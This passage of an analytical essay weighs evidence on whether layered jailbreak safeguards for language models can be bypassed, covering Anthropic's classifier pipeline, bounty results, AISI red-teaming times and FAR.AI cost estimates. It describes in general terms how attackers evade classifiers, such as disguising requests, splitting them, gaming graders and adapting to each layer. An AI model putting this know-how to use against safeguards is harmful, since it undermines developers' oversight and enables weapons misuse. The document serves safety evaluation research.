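Part of this argument is that the earlier defenses broke, so the next one probably will too. The strength of this induction depends on how many independent cases there are and how closely the new defense resembles them. There are fewer independent cases than broken defenses. Three of the four filters in the study by Nasr and colleagues are small language models trained the same way on slightly different data. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both try to make the user's request more prominent. One could reasonably count the twelve defenses as six or seven failed ideas.

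A run of failures can also end. In a set of slides, Carlini (2022) contrasts defenses for neural networks with symmetric-key cryptography, in which two parties encrypt messages with a shared secret key. He suggests that cryptographers arrived at AES, a cipher he calls "basically perfect," within about six years, while machine-learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. He meant this as a criticism of his own field, but it also shows the limit of counting failures, because someone who had only tallied broken ciphers would have wrongly expected AES to be broken too.

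To go further, the pessimist needs to explain why the defenses broke and check whether the new safeguard shares the cause. One explanation is bad testing. In an essay on image defenses, Carlini wrote that evaluating a defense properly is hard, especially for people without a security background, and that there were too few qualified reviewers. Three leading conferences had each recently received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defenses, so some were bound to reach reviewers who could not spot a weak evaluation. Bad testing explains well why so many false claims were published, but the explanation applies poorly to a company that pays outside experts to attack its product for months before release. It also doesn't explain why the defenses were breakable, since better tests would have exposed the weaknesses without removing them.

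Another explanation is that trained models generalize unreliably to attacks they have not seen. Nasr and colleagues point out that filters are neural networks too, with the same weaknesses as the models they protect, and that training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed for image models. Mądry's adversarial training worked better because it generated new attacks against the model throughout training. This explanation applies to any new safeguard that relies on a trained model's decisions, including refusal training and classifiers. More training data or a larger classifier may make bypasses rarer without removing their cause.

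Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the cause may be harder to remove for language models than for images. Jailbreaks have no size limit, unlike changes to a picture, and nobody has a formal definition of harmful output. Without such a limit, designers have little prospect of proving a language model robust, though they can do so for some image classifiers. They also can't easily apply adversarial training to language models, because it needs a program that reliably finds strong attacks. Gradients are much less useful for finding attacks in text, since words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the best attacks often come from people. Rando and colleagues conclude that if researchers can't solve the small, well-defined image problem after a decade, they have little hope of solving the larger one.

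These difficulties also make test results less informative. If automated attacks on language models are weak, a developer who runs one and finds nothing learns less than a researcher testing an image model would, and should give the prior more weight. Reported breaks are also less certain, because automatic scorers can mistake harmless replies for successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which makes their results more trustworthy than most.

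Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to this. One is that stopping jailbreaks could be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the prompt. Researchers might find the internal activity that precedes a harmful answer and block it in all cases. Rando and colleagues reply that people can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, and that similar detection methods had failed for images. Since then, the results for Circuit Breakers and JBShield, which both work on a model's internal activity, have favored their view.

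Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attempt, but they see hardly any improvement against the strongest attacks. The results of Jain and colleagues fit that description quite well. Single attempts on the newest models almost never worked, but persistent attackers still succeeded more than half the time in some scenarios. The strongest attacks matter most for judging whether some bypass exists, though a developer worried about ordinary misuse should give more weight to the average attempt.

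The defenses that held give the explanation some independent support. If defenses broke simply because attackers are clever and designers careless, the filter in application code and the proven boundary should have failed about as often as the rest. Both have held in the cases tested so far, and neither relied on a trained model's judgment to make the security decision. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few recent papers with limited tests, but it suggests starting with a high probability of failure for safeguards that rely on a model to recognize an attack, and a lower one for those that limit what the system can do regardless of what it reads.

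That distinction gives little reason for optimism about chatbots that answer questions about biology or hacking. A program can check whether a response contains a specified password, or whether an agent has permission to send an email. No such rule can recognize every piece of dangerous advice, which may be new, paraphrased or spread over several answers, so developers still have to train models to detect it.

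## The case that layered production safeguards are a different kind of defense

The defenses the pessimist cites were mostly single methods. Researchers published them and other researchers attacked them, but nobody was monitoring for attacks or fixing the weaknesses they exposed. A company that sells access to a model is in a better position because it can combine several safeguards, watch what gets through and fix the system while people are using it.

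Anthropic has described a layered system in two papers, and its researchers don't claim any single part is unbreakable. *Constitutional Classifiers* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but whatever slips through one will probably hit the next. The paper concludes that a company can defend against universal jailbreaks at a price it can afford, and recommends further defenses because testers will probably find more weaknesses.

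### One request through the system

Suppose someone asks Claude how to purify a restricted chemical and words the request to look harmless. The first obstacle is the model's refusal training, which is weak against a skilled attacker. In Anthropic's automated tests, a Claude model without classifiers blocked only 14% of jailbreak attempts.

A screen that needs little computation is already running when the model starts to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which this screen is a linear probe. The probe takes the numbers the model computes internally while processing the conversation, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The paper estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters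 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

One odd word could raise the score by accident, so the system averages the score over neighboring tokens. Some harmful conversations also begin innocently, and because the training data has one label per conversation, ordinary training would teach the probe to treat innocent openings as suspicious. The researchers avoided this by giving the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm.

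A high score does not lead to a refusal. The system passes the exchange to a much larger classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose, which processes the request and the answer together. It then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the result is above a threshold, the system stops the answer partway through.

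Anthropic tried this on real traffic for a month from December 2025, running the classifiers in the background without acting on their decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Users would not notice about 99% of the probe's escalations, so the developers can set it to react to slight suspicions.

The other layers act later. Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement of the first system that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness. A developer can also ban their accounts, as the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does. Updates can be quick because Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution," a list of plain-English rules about what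 to allow and block. To cover a new danger, staff revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

### Results in automated tests

The first system, from 2025, used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer. Anthropic's researchers tested it with thousands of prompts that combined known jailbreaking techniques to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers had not been trained on some of these techniques. They reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

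This was a static evaluation. Some of the prompts came from attacks meant to get past classifiers in general, but nobody adapted them to the finished system. The researchers also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their own jailbreak prompts as possible while limiting false alarms. Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also passed tests of this kind, so the drop to 4.4% should do little to persuade a pessimist.

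In further testing, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that the first system handled badly. Both exploited the fact that it judged requests and answers separately. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that processes the whole exchange, then did two more rounds of work to reduce the compute it needed. The table compares the four versions in the later paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026.

| Version | Computing cost, with the first version as 100% | Share of real traffic refused |
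|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic says that the last version adds about 1% to the cost of running a model and refuses 87% less often than the original system. The 87% figure compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. Anthropic's researchers also rebuilt the original design and measured its refusals on real traffic, and the drop is only about a third when compared with that result. The saving in cost is much more impressive, and it also matters for security because a developer who can screen every exchange for 1% extra has little reason to leave any unscreened.

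The later paper's automated robustness test used about 7,000 exchanges saved from human red-teaming, so these attacks were also fixed in advance. The probe alone let through roughly 1.4% of them, nearly matching the Haiku-based classifier, and the two together did better than either. But human testers did attack the final version, and they found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours.

### A narrow target and room for error

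The strongest argument for treating layered production safeguards differently is that their task is easier. A filter against prompt injection has to recognize instructions that shouldn't be there, which can look like any other office message. Nasr and colleagues report that many of their successful injections were not obviously harmful, so the filters could not have flagged them without blocking a lot of legitimate text. Detailed help with a chemical weapon is much rarer in ordinary conversations and usually easier to recognize. A developer who only has to block such help can train a classifier on that one subject and accept some mistakes on closely related topics.

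A system that accepts some mistaken refusals gains a safety margin. It refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so a dangerous request has to look very different to get through. A chatbot can refuse a few innocent chemistry questions, and most users will never notice.

The width of the margin depends on how many refusals the developer will tolerate. Human testers attacked Anthropic's first prototype for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. No company could sell a system like that, and the result is weak evidence of how well a system that refuses one exchange in 2,000 would hold up. In the 2025 paper, refusals also rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole.

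Anthropic accepted a wider margin for Claude Fable 5, which has the hacking abilities of a model the company had decided not to release to the public. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a less capable model. A day later the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic said it was working to reduce such errors, and each correction narrows the margin a little.

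The narrow target and the margin both affect whether a bypass exists at all. In the extreme case, a model that refuses everything has no jailbreaks. At realistic settings, the margin rules out some attacks that would otherwise work, but an attacker doesn't have to stay near the boundary. She can disguise a request so well that the classifier assigns it to another subject, and a wider margin around chemistry won't catch it.

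However, disguising a request can also make the model's answer less accurate. Anthropic's researchers took two attacks that had worked against the first system and used them to disguise a set of hard science questions for Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers but receive bad advice, which a novice would struggle to recognize. But because the loss varied so much between the two attacks, the researchers expected that others could find attacks that reduce accuracy less.

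Money also helps developers build stronger safeguards. Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke were versions of BERT, a fairly old language model, while Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own recent models. In the 2025 paper, classifiers were consistently more robust when they were larger or trained on more data. Money also funds bounties, which reached $35,000 in the later campaigns. All of this should make bypasses rarer. But the size and data trends come from fixed test sets, and they give no reason to expect errors to disappear at any size.

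### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the share of attacks that gets through all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose that the attacks that fool the first layer also tend to fool the others, so that the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them. Then the share is

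$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025,$$

or 2.5%, which is 25 times as many.

Anthropic's researchers measured the effect of adding layers on a sample of prompts from the campaign against their prototype. They kept the campaign's threshold for a harmful answer, which was half the detail of an unsafeguarded answer. With safety training alone, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The request classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that got past the model, and the answer classifier missed one in four of the rest. We can't tell how much their mistakes overlap, because the paper's comparison doesn't include the answer classifier on its own.

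The later system's designers tried to reduce the overlap. On the saved red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Anthropic concludes that the probe and the classifier each catch things the other misses, which would explain why they work better together. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the probe and the classifiers in that experiment learned from the same conversations, and the probe's labels came from another of Anthropic's classifiers. If those labels were wrong about some kind of harmful answer, the probe probably learned the same mistake.

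Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. That may be true for outsiders, who can't observe the activity. But the JBShield detector also relied on internal activity, and attackers with full access to that activity got past it about half the time.

A bigger problem is that the arithmetic treats attacks as random draws from a fixed set. An adaptive attacker drops what fails and improves what works, so her later attacks will be ones that several layers tend to miss. This pushes the system toward the 2.5% case or worse. If she can tell which layer stopped her, she may also be able to get past the layers one at a time. Three layers that each stop nine attempts out of ten might then take her about 30 attempts to get through instead of 1,000.

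Even at the optimistic pass rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 unrelated attacks has a 63% chance that at least one gets through. At 2.5%, they need only about 40 attempts for the same chance. Independent layers would therefore require 25 times as many attempts, which could be enough to stop many people. But the system would still have a bypass unless every attack that gets past one layer fails against another.

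Bugs in the surrounding software can also defeat layers that work. During the campaign against Anthropic's prototype, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the output, which made it seem that one tester had found a universal jailbreak.

### Attacks on combined safeguards

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) provides some support for layering. Luo and Han compared 15 defenses that check or alter requests or check answers, then tested combinations of the better ones. No defense was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss of usefulness. However, they chose the attacks before the combinations, and all the attacks were existing techniques, sent in a single message by someone who could not look inside the model. The study therefore suggests that layers help against people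 who reuse old jailbreaks, but it does not show how well they work against someone who designs a new one.

Combinations of defenses fared much worse against attackers who adapted. Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors does not solve the underlying problem, and that their attacks still succeeded when several guardrails worked together. This is evidence against the claim that layering eliminates bypasses, but the study did not test anything like Anthropic's system. It mostly examined each defense by itself, and its search program received the filters' confidence scores as feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop some unskilled attackers.

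*STACK* (2025), by the research group FAR.AI, tested layered pipelines more directly. The group built a pipeline from open-source parts that reduced attack success to 0% on a set of catastrophic-misuse requests, but an attack designed for such pipelines then succeeded 71% of the time. The pipeline's classifiers were only prompted with a few examples, while Anthropic's are extensively trained, so a company's pipeline might well hold up better. Still, the result shows that a pipeline can score perfectly on a static test without being secure.

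### Repair and the risk of being caught

Nasr and colleagues titled their paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, but a company can respond after the attacker moves. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company can retrain its classifiers, and the jailbreak may stop working. Researchers who publish a defense rarely have users to protect or a reason to keep repairing it.

Repair limits how long people can use a known bypass. To take invented numbers, suppose attackers discover and share a universal jailbreak every 60 days, and the developer hears about each one and fixes it within 6 days. A publicly known jailbreak would then work only about a tenth of the time. The system could still be bypassed on every day of the year, because the next jailbreak would already exist, undiscovered. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly might be able to use it for much longer.

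Attackers also risk being noticed. A researcher attacking a downloaded model can fail 10,000 times in private, but failed attempts against a commercial product leave records. When Anthropic's researchers counted attempts in their own campaigns, they included only users whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time. That threshold is 100 times the refusal rate in ordinary traffic, so a persistent attacker should be easy to spot.

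Innocent users will sometimes look like attackers, so the developer has to investigate before banning anyone, which takes staff and time. A chemistry student could easily get three refusals in an afternoon, because refusals aren't random. If they were random and occurred 0.05% of the time, someone with 200 exchanges would have roughly one chance in 6,500 of getting at least three. Monitoring also works best against attackers who fail often, and does little against someone who buys a working jailbreak and succeeds on the first attempt.

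Monitoring and repair make a bypass harder to find, shorten its useful life and limit what people can do with it, though they don't change whether today's version has one. Those effects may be what matters most to a company trying to prevent a catastrophe. But monitoring and repair are the least tested part of the argument, because the results in both papers come from the classifiers.

The history of Anthropic's own system is better evidence of whether a bypass exists. Testers in its bounty program found no universal jailbreak of the third version in the table, which runs a small classifier followed by a larger one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. That version already had a narrow target, a safety margin, a well-funded developer and more than one layer. Its successor adds the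 probe, which may well be an improvement, but anyone estimating whether the successor has a bypass should give that footnote more weight than any number of broken image classifiers.

Anthropic's researchers also tried to estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. They model a weapons project as a series of steps and, based on their most successful tester, assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a project is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The researchers present this as an illustration. It makes sense for an attacker who has to find a new trick for every question, but not for one with a universal jailbreak, because the technique that works on the first step will probably work on the other nine.

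## What happened in public challenges and bounties

Companies also pay outsiders to attack their layered safeguards. Bug bounties reward people who report a particular kind of weakness. Some bounties are open only to invited participants, while anyone can enter a public challenge. In both, participants adapt their attacks to the specific system they are attacking.

The table covers bounties and challenges for Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. All of them were about biological, chemical or similar weapons, except the one for Claude Fable 5, which was about hacking. "Half detail" means at least 50% of an unguarded model's score. The companies reported all the results themselves.

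| Safeguards and date | Participants and effort | Access | Top prize | Needed to count as universal | Universal jailbreaks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published early 2025 | 183 active, over 3,000 hours | Invited, with a description of the system | $15,000 | Ten answers at half detail | None |
| Public demo on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February 2025 | 339 who passed a level, about 3,700 hours | Open to all, with automatic grading | $20,000 | One strategy for eight detailed answers | One |
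| Separate request and answer classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published January 2026 | 695,000 attempts | Programmers' interface (API) | At least $25,000 | Eight answers at half detail | Four |
| Whole-exchange classifier on Claude Opus 4, published January 2026 | 226,000 attempts | API | At least $25,000 | Eight answers at half detail | One |
| Small classifier, then a larger one, on Claude Opus 4, published January 2026 | 569,000 attempts | API | $35,000 | Eight answers at half detail | None in the bounty, some outside it |
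| Probe, then probe and larger classifier, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, published January 2026 | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | API | $35,000 | Eight answers at half detail | None |
| Claude Fable 5, launched June 2026 | Over 1,000 hours | Coding-agent software with extra tools | Cash rewards | Using the model as if it had no safeguards | None |
| GPT-5, from September 2025 | Vetted applicants | New chat | $25,000 | One prompt for ten answers, without triggering moderation | No result in the program notice |
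| GPT-5.5, April to July 2026 | Vetted applicants | OpenAI's Codex Desktop app | $25,000, later $50,000 | One prompt for five answers, without triggering moderation | No result in the program notice |

### A prototype that held and a demo that did not

Anthropic ran its first bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic's central estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours, and "over 3,000" is the low end of its range. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

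Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions when the researchers required only half the detail. When they required full detail, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The campaign's failure to find a universal jailbreak depended heavily on the choice of questions. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. A jailbreak has to work on even the hardest question to count as universal, so the campaign might have found one if two or three questions had been replaced.

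The most successful reports mainly exploited the grader, an AI system that gave points for details in an answer, rather than getting past the classifiers. Anthropic's researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's. This makes the near misses less worrying but also weakens the null result, because efforts to fool the grader did not test the classifiers.

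In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a system that covered only chemical weapons. The system seems to have been the updated design, which had smaller classifiers than the prototype and refused far fewer ordinary requests. The prototype had refused about 44% of them.

Anthropic reports that the demo held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for several questions. The other two did not meet its definition of universal, but any of the four would have been enough for someone who only wanted the eight answers. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

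The prizes were announced on the third day, a few days before the first complete successes. The money may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to keep trying, but participants had also had more time to practice by the time of those successes.

Anthropic points out that the demo made an attacker's job easier in two ways. Participants learned from the automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not repair the classifiers during the week.

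The prototype was probably stronger than the demo system, since it refused so much more, but the two outcomes alone don't establish this. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at random, and finding one takes an average of *m* hours of everyone's combined effort. The chance that a campaign of *h* hours finds none is then

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-h/m}.$$

The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been equally easy to break, a 3,000-hour campaign would have found nothing about 44% of the time, and a 4,720-hour campaign about 28% of the time. A rate based on a single find is very rough, but at that rate two equally strong systems could easily have had these different results.

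### Four more campaigns at Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited researchers to attack updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved them to Claude Opus 4. These programs probably produced some of the results in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which cover the same models.

The original design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers, did worst. The people who found its four universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only one found for the whole-exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures exclude time spent by people who failed, so they greatly understate the total effort per jailbreak.

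Anthropic's blog post about the final version mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first-generation system, presumably the one from the demo, and omits the four in the paper.

Participants made 569,000 attempts on the third version, a small classifier followed by a larger one, but found none of the universal jailbreaks that experts outside the program found. This is the clearest evidence that a large, well-paid bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that others can find. Anthropic's researchers don't identify the experts, who may have had better access than the participants. In other tests, Anthropic gave government red-teamers the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks.

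Participants found one serious weakness in the final version, an attack that took 30 hours to find and got answers to more than five of the eight questions, but not all of them. One in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four campaigns, and the researchers describe the result as their strongest.

However, there were too few jailbreaks to show a clear improvement. Participants found four universal jailbreaks of the original design in 695,000 attempts, or one per 174,000. If the final version had been no better, Anthropic would still have had about a 32% chance of reporting none in 198,000 attempts.

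This calculation treats attempts in different campaigns as equally good, but they probably weren't. For the last two versions, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, replaced four of the eight target questions and raised the top prize. It also paid a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, which gave participants a reason to go beyond the 50% threshold. These changes should have made participants more effective, so the final null result deserves somewhat more weight than it would based on the number of attempts alone.

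But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so some participants may not have bothered to finish or report them. That would lower the count of serious weaknesses without making the system safer.

### Fable 5 and its successor

The bounty for Claude Fable 5 required participants to get a model to complete realistic hacking tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or compromising a target system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two competitions run with Gray Swan, a private one in which participants attacked Fable 5 and a public one in which they attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with similar safeguards. Participants in the public competition had made about 100,000 attempts by June 5, four days before Fable 5's launch.

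Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Participants could write the model's standing instructions, send several prompts and get help from other AI models, provided the tested model did the essential thinking. A capable criminal would work more like this than by typing a list of questions into a chat window.

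Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If finding one took as much combined effort as in the 2025 demo, a 1,000-hour campaign would fail to find one about 76% of the time. The comparison is crude because the tasks and tools were so different. Anthropic also later said that its testers had spent thousands of hours in total. Still, the bounty's hours alone are little reason for confidence.

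Anthropic also defined success strictly, requiring a universal jailbreak to let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long task. AISI warned that these times don't measure the safeguards' relative strength. Still, a technique that gets answers to many separate questions might well have counted as universal in Anthropic's weapons bounties, where participants needed only eight or ten answers.

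A different outside tester reported that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single requests, even when the tester combined them with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. AISI's quick success with single questions shows that this result was little evidence of how the model would handle new attacks.

In the system card, Anthropic expected these safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust. A short campaign that found no universal jailbreak is therefore roughly what Anthropic would have expected even if one existed.

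After the launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may be right, but it was judging a claim against its own product. When the government lifted its export controls on the model, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned a HackerOne program for possible cyber jailbreaks. The program would give researchers a regular way to submit such claims, though Anthropic will presumably still decide which ones count.

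Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes tests of the model by two outside organizations, automated attacks by Gray Swan, and Anthropic's own evaluation. The company found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. The term presumably refers to the severity scale Anthropic had drafted with its partners. That scale can give even a universal jailbreak a low rating, so finding no critical-severity jailbreak is different from finding no universal jailbreak.

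Anthropic also changed its rules for users, who may now use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities required a jailbreak. A developer can therefore have fewer jailbreaks to report partly because it prohibits less.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

The rules of OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) excluded many attacks that would give someone the answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. The top prize was for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten in a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could win $10,000.

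OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and kept the top prize at $25,000. It no longer listed a set prize for answering every question with several prompts, but OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success, as in the GPT-5 program. NeuronFeed (2026) gives the testing period as April 28 to July 27. Participants could attack GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, so even a clear null result would be weak evidence about the same model in other products.

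Someone who got every answer but needed a different prompt for each question would have failed OpenAI's main test. But reducing the list from ten questions to five made the test easier, especially if OpenAI dropped the hardest ones. The rule against triggering moderation is sensible because a real attacker also has to avoid attention. However, it means that a null result could be due to either good monitoring or the model's refusal to answer.

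In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private program, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top prize to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The notice includes no results, and we can't infer from the larger prize whether anyone had won the earlier one. Participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so they can't publish what they found. Without results, these programs are no reason to raise or lower an estimate of how likely it is that the safeguards can be bypassed.

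### Prizes, skill and time

A successful attack proves that a bypass existed, however small the prize or short the campaign, but not that a real attacker would have succeeded without a grader's help or a description of the system. When no one finds a bypass, the result is harder to interpret, because participants may have failed for reasons that have little to do with the safeguards.

One possible reason is the low pay. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys, or about $20 an hour based on Anthropic's central estimate of the time spent. The demo's $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour. Most participants earned little or nothing, and experienced security researchers can usually find better-paid work. Some take part for the challenge or recognition, but others probably stay away or give up early. Criminals who expect to make money from cyberattacks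 have a stronger incentive, and Anthropic expected them to try to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

The demo and OpenAI's programs offered a prize only for the first success, which also affects the count. Once someone has won, everyone else has less reason to continue, so if only one universal jailbreak is reported, that may be because people stopped looking.

Participants' skill matters more than the hours they spend. Only four of the demo's 339 participants, or about 1.2%, cleared all eight levels. If people that skilled are equally rare elsewhere, a bounty with 50 participants has about a 55% chance of including none of them, however many hours the participants spend. Companies try to improve these odds by inviting experts, which probably helps, though the experts who broke the third version of Anthropic's system were outside its bounty.

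A public challenge or bounty campaign ends on a date the company chooses, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the system is in use. If Anthropic had closed its demo after five days, it would have reported no universal jailbreak, although a participant broke the system within the next two days.

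## The view that the effort to find a bypass matters most

Whether a safeguard is recorded as broken depends partly on when the testers stopped. People who hold the third view would therefore rather record how much time, skill and money it took to find the first bypass.

People who hold this view argue that if nearly every safeguard has a bypass, calling one "breakable" doesn't distinguish it from the rest. A 95% or 99% prior that a new safeguard can be bypassed may well be right, but it applies equally to a model that a novice can jailbreak in ten minutes and to one that would take a specialist a week. A developer that knows how much effort a bypass takes can compare it with the effort likely attackers would make, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

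### Expert hours at AISI

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no record of those tests would show the same result for every system. The time taken to find a jailbreak is more informative. Between two systems released six months apart, the time an expert red-teamer took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 40-fold.

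An attack counted if it got the model to comply with a high proportion of requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. According to a caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

The 40-fold difference also comes from comparing two kinds of work. The expert found and applied a public attack against the earlier system, but had to develop a new one against the later system. Ten minutes is therefore how long it took to find and reuse somebody else's discovery, and AISI doesn't report how long the original discovery took. The later system was still better, presumably because public attacks no longer worked on it. But these figures aren't enough to determine whether inventing an attack had become 40 times harder or only twice as hard.

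In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) called attack time a "pretty rough metric." His team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. If a developer advertises the time for its best-defended subject, customers may learn very little about how well the model is defended on other subjects.

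Newer and more capable models do not automatically take longer to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards.

AISI's results from 2026 suggest that expert times have not kept growing at that pace. According to The Decoder, AISI's universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop and also worked on tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure is for hacking rather than biology, so it can't extend the earlier comparison. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so an unchanged time could mean that both the safeguards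 and the attacks have improved.

### A price in dollars

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the monetary cost of a universal jailbreak. In June and July 2026, their team at FAR.AI tested models from four companies with 1,500 attacks each. They had split known jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, into 67 components. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

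An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. The table shows the results for each company's latest model.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
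|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The two lower prices are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 figure for each of the other models is a lower bound that FAR.AI calculated, not an amount it spent.

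Skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert did not tailor the attacks to either model, so a specialist who did would probably do better.

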